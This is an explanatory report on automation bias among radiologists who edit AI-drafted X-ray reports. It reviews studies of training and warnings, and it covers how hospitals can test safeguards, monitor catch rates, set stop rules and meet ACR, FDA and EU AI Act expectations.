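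If a radiologist catches three of only eight findings that the drafts missed, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 75 percent. The figures are good enough to start a conversation but not to rank colleagues, unless the department combines several sessions. They probably also overstate how well the radiologist checks drafts, because so many of the session's drafts are wrong.

A department with only an hour for training could show each draft right after the unaided reading. This teaches the habit of reading first, but because radiologists can compare the draft with a fresh opinion, they will catch more of its errors than they would in a workflow where the draft comes first.

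### Doctors who had already taken a course

In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of how far doctors follow a chatbot's mistakes. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were given the original recommendations, and the rest were given a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

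Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since the advice differed in only three cases, the gap in those cases may have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

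The trial cannot show whether training helped, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The gap between the groups also partly reflects the correct advice that the comparison group had on the three altered cases, since a doctor who ignored the flawed advice would still have lacked that help. A third group without any AI would have separated this effect from automation bias. The trial still makes it unlikely that a 20-hour course is enough on its own, because these doctors could have resisted the errors well only if the missing help caused a large part of the gap.

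*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomised trial, in which all 60 doctors had also received AI training. The trial can therefore measure how access to a language model affects trained doctors, but not the effect of the training.

Doctors trained to use AI can still benefit from help when judging a case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 such doctors judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light indicated which recommendations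 to doubt, so it was a second opinion as much as a reminder. The published summary gives one score for all six cases and doesn't show whether the doctors also rejected some good advice.

### What a warning can do

The best evidence on warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all of the same kind, with a narrow majority of one colour. The participants then sorted 25 more samples without AI.

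In the first experiment, 175 students read different descriptions of the AI before they started. In the second, 198 volunteers recruited online read either a general warning that AI can be biased and wrong or only a sentence about how it can reduce human error.

| What participants read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample once the AI was off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 7% |
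| "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| No general warning | about 30% | about 28% |

A warning reduced errors substantially. In the first experiment, the only clear difference between groups appeared in the second half of the AI phase, between students told about the 20 percent error rate and students told nothing. The uninformed students followed the AI more and more, while the warned students stayed cautious. The two ways of stating the same accuracy did not produce reliably different results, but giving the error rate takes no extra effort and might help.

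In a third experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants who worked without AI made fewer errors than both the warned and the unwarned participants who used it.

A warning may help less in a reading room than it did in the experiments. Participants read it minutes before a task that took about a quarter of an hour, whereas a radiologist may edit thousands of drafts in the months after a training course. *The Real Risk*, by educators at Virginia Tech Carilion, summarises an editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* arguing that generic warnings don't prevent automation bias in trainees after extended use. The experiments contradict the stronger claim that generic warnings don't help at all, but they cannot show that the benefit lasts.

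A warning also applies equally to every sentence of every draft, and it can make a radiologist more suspicious without helping them see a thin rim of air at the top of a lung. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training to reduce those biases has had inconsistent benefits.

### Knowing about errors and catching them

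Quizzes and attitude surveys can mislead hospitals about how well a course works, although both are inexpensive. After the first warning experiment, Vicente and Matute asked the students how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7 percent. Students who had read nothing about accuracy came closest, with an average guess of 22.3 percent, yet they had followed the wrong advice most often. Students told that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct guessed 35 percent.

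Students who trusted AI in health care more also tended to follow its wrong advice more, though the correlation was moderate (0.37). Students were asked about trust after the task, so they may have reported trusting the AI because they had just relied on it.

A radiologist could know that drafts often miss small pneumothoraxes and still sign a draft that misses one. Only measuring how often radiologists catch known errors in drafts can show whether training has changed what they do. AuntMinnie reports that experts called for education about automation bias in response to the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, but that experiment did not test any training.

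### When failures teach the wrong lesson

Showing people the AI's mistakes seems more convincing than telling them its error rate, and some studies have found that early failures make users less likely to follow its advice. Vicente and Matute point out that early failures can also make people too reluctant to use the AI. They kept its mistakes out of the first ten samples of their experiment so that a bad first impression would not distort the results.

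Doctors may be especially prone to distrusting algorithms. According to Medical Economics, about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override advice from algorithms, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This seems to conflict with the evidence of over-reliance, but both probably occur, depending on the task and on what the person has recently seen the software do.

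Training can do harm even when it helps radiologists catch more errors. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong. Before training, a radiologist catches five of these and leaves the correct drafts alone, so five reports contain an error. After a session full of spectacular failures, the radiologist catches eight, raising the catch rate from 50 to 80 percent, but also deletes a true finding from four of the 90 correct drafts, so six reports contain an error.

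The warning experiments could not have detected the harm from distrusting correct AI output. Sorting the samples was so easy that participants made very few errors where the AI was right, so distrusting it did them almost no harm. Radiologists who distrust a correct draft may dismiss a finding they would not have seen on their own. A practice session should therefore include plenty of correct drafts, some with subtle true findings, and report how many of these drafts the radiologist made worse alongside the catch rate.

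### Residents

Junior readers followed wrong advice most often in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and researchers in other fields have found much the same. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study in radiography, participants interpreted examinations before and after seeing an AI's heatmap and yes-or-no decision.

| Change in accuracy after AI feedback | All participants | Students only |
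| --- | --- | --- |
| AI correct | +13.4 points | +13.0 points |
| AI incorrect | −4.8 points | −9.6 points |
| Examinations with an abnormality | +7.6 points | −3.4 points |

The students gained as much as everyone else from correct feedback but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback. On abnormal examinations, they did slightly worse after seeing the AI than before. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable, and recommends teaching them about the limits of AI early and following their progress.

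Residents have a further problem because they are still learning what is normal. In the warning experiments, participants who had seen the AI's mistakes went on making similar ones after it was switched off. Vicente (2025) had found the same in an earlier experiment with a comparison group that never had AI. If a drafting model regularly labels slowly growing opacities "unchanged", a resident who edits its drafts for several years might learn to make the same mistake. This extrapolates far beyond experiments on tissue samples in a fictitious disease, but residents have much less prior knowledge than senior radiologists to help them recognize the model's mistakes.

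The evidence that established doctors lose skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study that compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, according to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*.

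A fall of six points is worrying, but the study was not randomised, and eWeek mentions that the number of procedures had risen, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, fewer than before AI arrived. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, similar software raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed as well. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would also explain part of the fall in detection when the doctors worked without AI.

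Unlike doctors who first learned to work without AI, residents who always start from a draft may never learn to report without one. Nobody appears to have followed residents for long enough to find out.

### Keeping some reading unaided

Residents need to learn to read images without a draft, even if drafts are usually available. They use this skill when they look for findings that a draft has missed, and they need it to write reports when the system is down or withholds a draft.

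The case for protecting this practice is strongest early in training. Sorantin and colleagues describe how new residents tend to work through a checklist deliberately, then shift to fast, intuitive recognition as they gain experience. A resident who spends those first months checking drafted sentences may become fast at checking text instead of reading images.

A department could have residents work without drafts at first, then introduce drafts for only some examinations. After writing an unaided report, the resident could open the draft and check for findings missing from either one. This also protects the patient, because the draft might correctly include a finding that both the resident and the supervisor overlooked.

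At Northwestern's average time saving, reading 20 X-rays a week without AI drafts would take a resident about 10 minutes longer. Supervisors might also need more time to correct the reports. Nobody has tested how much unaided practice is enough, so a department would have to periodically test residents on cases without AI and check that they were improving as earlier residents did. Keeping drafts from residents altogether would be a mistake, because they would then first work with them when they were already responsible for signing the reports.

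### AI feedback on residents' own reports

Some researchers think AI can improve residents' training rather than erode it. Supervising radiologists have less and less time to explain their corrections, but software could comment on every report. The clearest example is *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, in which Verdone, Cardall and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare residents' draft breast imaging reports with their supervisors' final versions.

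The team first had GPT-4o summarise the differences in 5,000 pairs of reports. The most common problems were unclear descriptions (35 percent), inconsistent terminology (32 percent) and omitted findings (28 percent). Four supervising radiologists and four residents then reviewed 100 other pairs, checking each for three types of error before seeing GPT-4o's answer and explanation.

| Type of error | GPT-4o agreed with the supervisors' majority | Residents found the feedback helpful |
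| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding omitted or added | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Technical term missing or misused | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Final category not supported by the description | 90.4% | 92.0% |

Agreement between GPT-4o and the human readers was lowest for technical terms, but the readers also disagreed with each other about these terms, often because a change was a matter of style.

These are good results for a tool that explains corrections, but they don't show that residents learned anything. The researchers did not test whether later reports improved, and people can find feedback helpful without changing what they do. GPT-4o worked only from text and treated the supervisor's report as correct. It could point out that the supervisor had added a mass, but the resident still had to go back to the mammogram to see what it looked like. Verdone and colleagues call for randomised trials of the long-term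 effect on learning.

These residents wrote a report before the AI commented on it, so they had already searched the images and reached their own conclusions. When the AI writes first, residents lose that practice. Supervisors also cannot judge a resident's ability as clearly from the corrections they make, because a resident who missed a finding might have seen it without the draft.

Feedback software could partly solve this by comparing the AI draft, the resident's edited version and the supervisor's final report. If the resident keeps the draft's description of an opacity as "unchanged" and the supervisor changes it to "larger", the resident has missed an error. If the resident adds a pneumothorax that the draft omitted and the supervisor keeps it, the resident has caught one. Residents could get a weekly list of the errors they caught and missed in their own cases, although it would leave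 out every error that the supervisor also missed.

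## Testing the safeguards and monitoring them in use

Almost none of these safeguards has published results on draft reports, so a hospital that adopts one has to find out for itself whether it helps radiologists catch more of the errors. Before launch, the hospital can run a reader study using drafts with known errors, without affecting patient care. After launch, it rarely knows which drafts are wrong, and most of the figures its software collects automatically can look good even when radiologists check drafts poorly.

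### A reader study before launch

To isolate the effect of a safeguard, radiologists have to edit the same drafts with and without it. A comparison of marked drafts with ordinary dictation would measure the drafts and the marks together. A study of a search list, for example, could run like this:

1. The organisers pick chest X-rays whose findings they know from later scans or an expert panel, and the hospital's own system drafts the reports.
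2. They keep the drafts that the system got wrong, and add seeded errors where one type is too rare. The wrong drafts must include both false statements and missed findings, because a search list may help with a missed pneumothorax and do nothing about a false "unchanged".
3. Each radiologist edits half of the X-rays with the list and half without it. The organisers swap the halves between radiologists.
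4. A separate group reports the same X-rays without drafts, to measure how many of the abnormalities radiologists recognise unaided.
5. Reviewers who don't know which reports involved the list compare each one with the known findings. They count the wrong drafts that radiologists corrected and, separately, the correct drafts that radiologists made worse.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends considering how often an error occurs, how likely people are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it once noticed, and how much harm it does if uncorrected. These factors can help testers choose which errors to include. A missed pneumothorax may be less common than a wrong remark about heart size, but it is harder to notice and more dangerous, so the test should include more cases of it.

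The catch rate is the share of errors that radiologists both notice and correct. If they notice 90 percent of errors and correct 80 percent of those, the catch rate is 72 percent. A safeguard may improve only one of these steps.

A study has to keep its results for correct and wrong drafts separate because it usually contains a much higher proportion of wrong drafts than real work does. For example, a study might include 80 wrong drafts and 80 correct ones. Without the safeguard, radiologists correct 50 of the wrong drafts and introduce an error into one correct draft, which leaves 31 reports with an error. With it, they correct 60 but introduce errors into four, which leaves 24. In a hospital where only 5 percent of drafts are wrong, the same rates give about 31 errors per 1,000 reports without the safeguard and 60 with it, because far more of the drafts are correct to begin with. A study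 therefore also needs many correct drafts, since four cases are too few to reliably estimate how often radiologists introduce errors.

### Washout and order

A radiologist who remembers a pneumothorax from an earlier session will add it to the report even if the safeguard has no effect. If radiologists see the same X-rays twice, the organisers have to leave a gap between sessions, called a washout period, for them to forget. The mammography and aneurysm experiments described earlier used gaps of about four to six weeks. In the design above, each radiologist sees each X-ray only once, so memory is not a problem.

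Half of the radiologists should start with the safeguard and half without it. Using the same order for everyone weakened several of the experiments described earlier, because a washout period doesn't remove the effects of practice.

Habits can also carry over when the same radiologists work with and without a safeguard. Someone who has used a search list all morning may keep running through it mentally after it is removed, which would make the safeguard look less useful than it is. Giving only some radiologists the safeguard avoids this, but such a study needs more people because radiologists differ so much in how well they check.

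### How many wrong drafts a study needs

To measure a catch rate near 70 percent to within 10 percentage points, a study needs about 81 wrong drafts. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where n is the number of wrong drafts, p is the expected catch rate and E is the margin of error. With p = 0.7 and E = 0.1, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81.

This formula assumes that the 81 results are independent, which is untrue if one radiologist edits several of the drafts. Some radiologists catch more errors than others, so nine drafts edited by one person provide less information than nine edited by nine people. Statisticians allow for this clustering by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of wrong drafts per radiologist, and ρ measures how similar one radiologist's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than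 results from different radiologists) to 1 (identical). If m is 9 and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8, so the study needs 146 wrong drafts, or 17 radiologists instead of nine. Giving every radiologist the same few errors on the same few X-rays causes a similar problem, because the result then depends heavily on how hard those images are.

Comparing two catch rates takes more drafts than measuring one. A study needs roughly 150 wrong drafts in each condition, before any allowance for clustering, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent. This sample size helps explain why the joint statement describes reader studies as difficult and expensive to do well.

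### Why the share of wrong drafts matters

The easiest way to include enough wrong drafts in a study is to make a third or half of the drafts wrong, but radiologists who keep finding errors may check more carefully than they would at work. If they do, a safeguard against complacency has little left to improve, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it is useless.

A study can also make a warning look too good if it includes a higher share of wrong drafts than radiologists see in practice. Suppose software flags 80 percent of wrong drafts and 10 percent of correct ones. If 30 of 100 drafts in the study are wrong, radiologists see 24 justified flags and 7 false ones, and learn to take the flags seriously. If only 5 of 100 are wrong in practice, they see 4 justified flags and 9 or 10 false ones, and may learn to dismiss them.

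Recruiting more radiologists can solve much of this problem. If 27 radiologists each edit 60 drafts, of which three are wrong (a realistic rate of 5 percent), the study has 81 wrong drafts. At Northwestern's average of about 160 seconds per report, each radiologist would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Allowing for clustering with the same ρ of 0.1 raises the number of radiologists needed to 33. A small department can't supply that many, but several hospitals with the same software could run the study together.

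A test before launch can't reproduce the complacency that radiologists may develop over months of good drafts. A good result justifies starting to use a safeguard, but the department has to keep measuring afterwards.

### Signals in routine use

A reporting system can log how radiologists handle drafts at almost no cost. Blinded re-reading, in which another radiologist interprets the same images without seeing the draft or the signed report, costs far more.

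| Signal | Change that might mean lax checking | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of drafts signed unedited | Rise | Better drafts, or fewer edits for style |
| Time to signature | Fall | Practice, or easier examinations |
| Edit distance | Fall | An update that matches the house style better |
| Use of the blank option | Fall | Better drafts, or new staff who don't know about it |
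| Errors found by blinded re-reading | Rise | Harder examinations, or stricter re-readers |

Edit distance is the number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the signed report. It does not measure the clinical importance of the changes. Changing "unchanged" to "larger" counts as one word but could be an important correction, while rewriting "No pleural effusion" as "Pleural spaces clear" counts as three and corrects nothing. A department can improve the measure by counting only changes to whether a finding is present, its side, its severity and how it has changed over time, but this still misses errors that radiologists did not notice.

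Time to signature can be misleading because it includes time spent on phone calls, and because a radiologist who opens ten reports and signs them together will seem slow. It is more informative once re-reading has identified some wrong drafts. If radiologists spend as little time on those as on correct ones, they probably aren't noticing the errors.

Log data are most useful for deciding when to look more closely. If the share of unedited drafts jumps from 55 to 70 percent in the week after a software update, the department should re-read a sample from that week.

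The joint statement suggests two other routine checks. A hospital can watch for unusual month-to-month changes in how often the AI reports a finding, and it can regularly run the software on a fixed set of known cases. The statement describes a breast screening product whose update changed the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) so much that users had to readjust its threshold. Both checks can detect a change in the drafts, but not in how well radiologists correct them, because no radiologist takes part in the checks.

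### What re-reading can measure

In live use, a department has to find the wrong drafts before it can calculate a catch rate. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, a radiologist would have to re-read about 1,620 examinations to find 81 wrong drafts. That would take about 85 hours at 189 seconds per examination, Northwestern's average for a report written without a draft.

The re-reader also makes mistakes, which can make radiologists appear to catch far fewer errors than they do. Suppose 81 of the 1,620 drafts are wrong and radiologists caught 57 of them, a catch rate of 70 percent. If the re-reader misreads 4 percent of the other 1,539 examinations, about 62 correct drafts will look wrong. The signed reports agree with those drafts, so the department will count 62 more uncaught errors and calculate a catch rate of 40 percent. Whenever the re-reader disagrees with a draft, a second expert or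 a panel has to decide who is right, preferably using later scans.

Departments can save time by re-reading a larger share of the examinations where errors are likely or dangerous, such as X-rays taken after a central line is placed. They then have to weight the results, because the sample no longer represents ordinary work.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

One shortcut is to compare the AI's output with the signed report and count how often they agree. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, does this in Assess-AI, a registry that monitors AI tools in hospitals. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the findings from each report, for example by answering whether the radiologist reports a brain bleed. The registry treats that answer as "surrogate ground truth" and compares it with the AI's result. It accepts only final reports, according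 to ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024).

This method makes sense when a detection tool looks for one condition and the radiologist writes an independent report. If the radiologist started from the AI's text, the comparison is partly between the draft and itself. Take 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and assume that radiologists leave the correct ones alone:

| Wrong drafts corrected | Agreement between draft and signed report | Signed reports with an error |
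| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 50 | 96% | 10 |
| 10 of 50 | 99% | 40 |
| 0 of 50 | 100% | 50 |

Agreement rises as checking gets worse. A department that stopped checking would have a perfect score.

Assess-AI also lets hospitals investigate cases where the AI and the report disagree, using a local program that ACR (2026) describes as part of a closed loop for improving quality. For draft reports, those cases would include the errors that radiologists caught but not the ones they missed. However, the ACR did not design the registry for whole drafts, and the uses it lists are mostly single findings, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and badly placed tubes. None is a comparison with an earlier examination, so the registry could not check the invented draft's "unchanged" opacity.

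### Randomly assigned blank reports

A department can get an independent comparison by having the software withhold some drafts at random. The system still drafts a report for every examination, but for a small share, such as 5 percent, the radiologist starts from a blank report without seeing the draft. Because the selection is random, the hidden and visible drafts should contain errors at about the same rate.

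The department then looks for important disagreements between the AI's draft and the radiologist's report, including cases where the draft was hidden from the radiologist. Experts decide which version is right without knowing which one the AI wrote.

| Per 1,000 examinations | Draft shown | Draft hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements in which the radiologist was right | 25 | 40 |
| Disagreements in which the draft was right | 15 | 50 |

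When radiologists couldn't see the draft, they were right and the draft was wrong in 40 of every 1,000 examinations. When they could see it, this fell to 25, so the drafts caused about 15 errors. The drafts also prevented about 35 errors, because cases in which the draft was right and the radiologist was wrong fell from 50 to 15. The drafts helped on average, but a safeguard should reduce the errors they caused.

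This comparison takes much less work than re-reading everything, since the experts judge only 130 disagreements among 2,000 examinations. It can't produce a full catch rate, because cases in which the draft and the radiologist made the same mistake don't show up in either group. The department can still estimate how many extra errors the drafts caused.

A difference of 40 against 25 could still be due to chance. With 5,000 examinations in each group, the same rates would give 200 against 125, which is very unlikely to be chance. A department that reports 1,000 X-rays a day and hides 5 percent of the drafts would collect 5,000 reports written without seeing the draft in 100 working days. A radiologist who reports 100 X-rays a day would write five of them this way, which would add about two and a half minutes to the day, based on the average time saved per report at Northwestern.

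The assignment has to stay random. If a radiologist can ask to see a hidden draft, the examination should still be analyzed as part of the hidden group, because radiologists will probably ask more often in hard cases. Examinations for which the system abstained belong in neither group. The same method can test a safeguard, such as a search list, by switching it on for a random half of the drafts.

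Radiologists ordinarily start from a blank report, so hiding the AI draft for some patients should raise few ethical problems while nobody knows whether drafts make patients safer. If evidence grows that they do, those patients could lose out. Radiologists could then record their own reading of these patients' images before seeing the draft, and the department would compare the two.

### Seeded errors in live care

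Planting errors in live drafts could show directly whether a radiologist would catch a particular dangerous error, which random blank reports can't do. The department would also know exactly which drafts were wrong without re-reading any. But it would have to deliberately add a false statement to the report of a patient who needs treatment, or omit a true finding from it.

The obvious way to keep planted errors from reaching the ward is software that, when the radiologist signs, reveals the error and holds the report until someone corrects it. This would probably work nearly every time, but a failure would be serious. If a department plants 81 errors and radiologists catch 70 percent, about 24 false reports would be signed, and only the software could stop them from reaching the ward. It offers no protection if the radiologist has already phoned the treating doctor with the result, or if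 a doctor can read the unsigned draft.

Radiologists who know that some errors in the drafts are deliberate may also spend time wondering whether a strange sentence is a test. They may stop reporting real faults in the software because they assume someone planted them.

A safer method uses old examinations with seeded errors, as in the practice session described earlier, though radiologists who know they are taking a test will probably check more carefully. Mixing old cases into the normal worklist would be more realistic, but the software would have to keep the resulting reports out of patients' records and prevent anyone from acting on them.

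Since these alternatives exist, a hospital should not plant errors in the drafts of current patients just to measure the catch rate more precisely. If it considers this, an ethics board should review the plan, radiologists should agree to it beforehand, and none of the errors should involve urgent findings. Patients also have a strong claim to be told, because the test adds risk to their care without benefiting them.

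### When to stop

A department should decide before launch what would make it switch drafts off. After a few months, staff will depend on the time saved and may find reasons to explain bad results away. Sensible rules might include the following:

- If a draft appears in the wrong patient's report, drafting stops at once until someone has found the cause.
- If a new software version performs worse on the fixed set of known cases, the hospital keeps the old version or does without drafts.
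- If radiologists with drafts miss clearly more pneumothoraxes than radiologists who start blank, X-rays taken after line placement move to a read-first order.
- If reports that began as drafts contain more important errors overall than randomly assigned blank ones, blank reports become the default.

The rules also need numerical thresholds. With only 81 wrong drafts, a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 63 percent is well within the margin of error, and a department that reacts to every such fall will switch drafts on and off for no reason. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent. Limiting the monthly chance to 0.5 percent lowers the yearly chance to about 6 percent, but the department will then take longer to notice a real decline.

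When an error is rare and severe, the department should pause AI drafting without waiting for statistical certainty. One draft in the wrong patient's report proves that a fault exists, and a pause loses only the time that drafts would have saved. The department should also name a person who can order the pause without asking a committee, and decide what evidence would allow drafting to resume.

### What the rules ask

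In May 2026 the ACR's Council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI that ACR had developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) calls it the first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical work. According to ACR, the parameter guides practices in setting up a governance group, keeping an inventory of AI tools and their versions, testing each tool locally before use, monitoring it for drift and safety problems, defining stop rules, and protecting patients' privacy.

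These steps suit drafting software well. The inventory, for instance, lets a department link a change in its catch rate to a software update. But a hospital could follow every step while measuring only the AI's performance, and never find out whether its radiologists correct wrong drafts. A governance group should therefore include the catch rate in its safety monitoring.

Practices that follow this guidance can earn a quality designation from the ACR, which is also developing formal accreditation. The ACR Council is expected to approve the accreditation programme in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's report from the June SIIM meeting. By June, 26 health systems with 171 facilities had joined Assess-AI.

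The FDA's requirements are hard to predict because it does not appear to have authorised any drafting product and so has set no precedent. The joint statement quotes an FDA proposal on updates to AI devices in general, under which the FDA would expect manufacturers "to commit to the principles of transparency and real-world performance monitoring". In comments to the FDA, the ACR presents Assess-AI as a way to monitor AI models in practice. For draft reports, monitoring would mean little if it measured only agreement between the draft and the signed report. A manufacturer could provide better evidence by running a reader study before approval and hiding some drafts from radiologists at random afterwards.

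Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on its output), and disregard or override the output. A blank-report option and an easy way to reject a sentence would make overriding easier. The warning experiments described earlier suggest that awareness is a weaker aim than catching errors. A manufacturer that wants to show that oversight works should therefore measure the catch rate instead of relying on a notice about automation bias.

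Article 14 does not apply to medical devices yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the high-risk requirements will now apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than previously planned, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the requirements cover AI devices that need assessment by an outside body under medical device law. Products already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities are treated separately, which could matter for public hospitals.

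The details may still change. Mondaq adds that the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the corresponding AI Act requirements can be limited. Until then, a hospital that buys drafting software in Europe can set its own requirements in the contract, including access to the original drafts and the ability to hide a random share of them.
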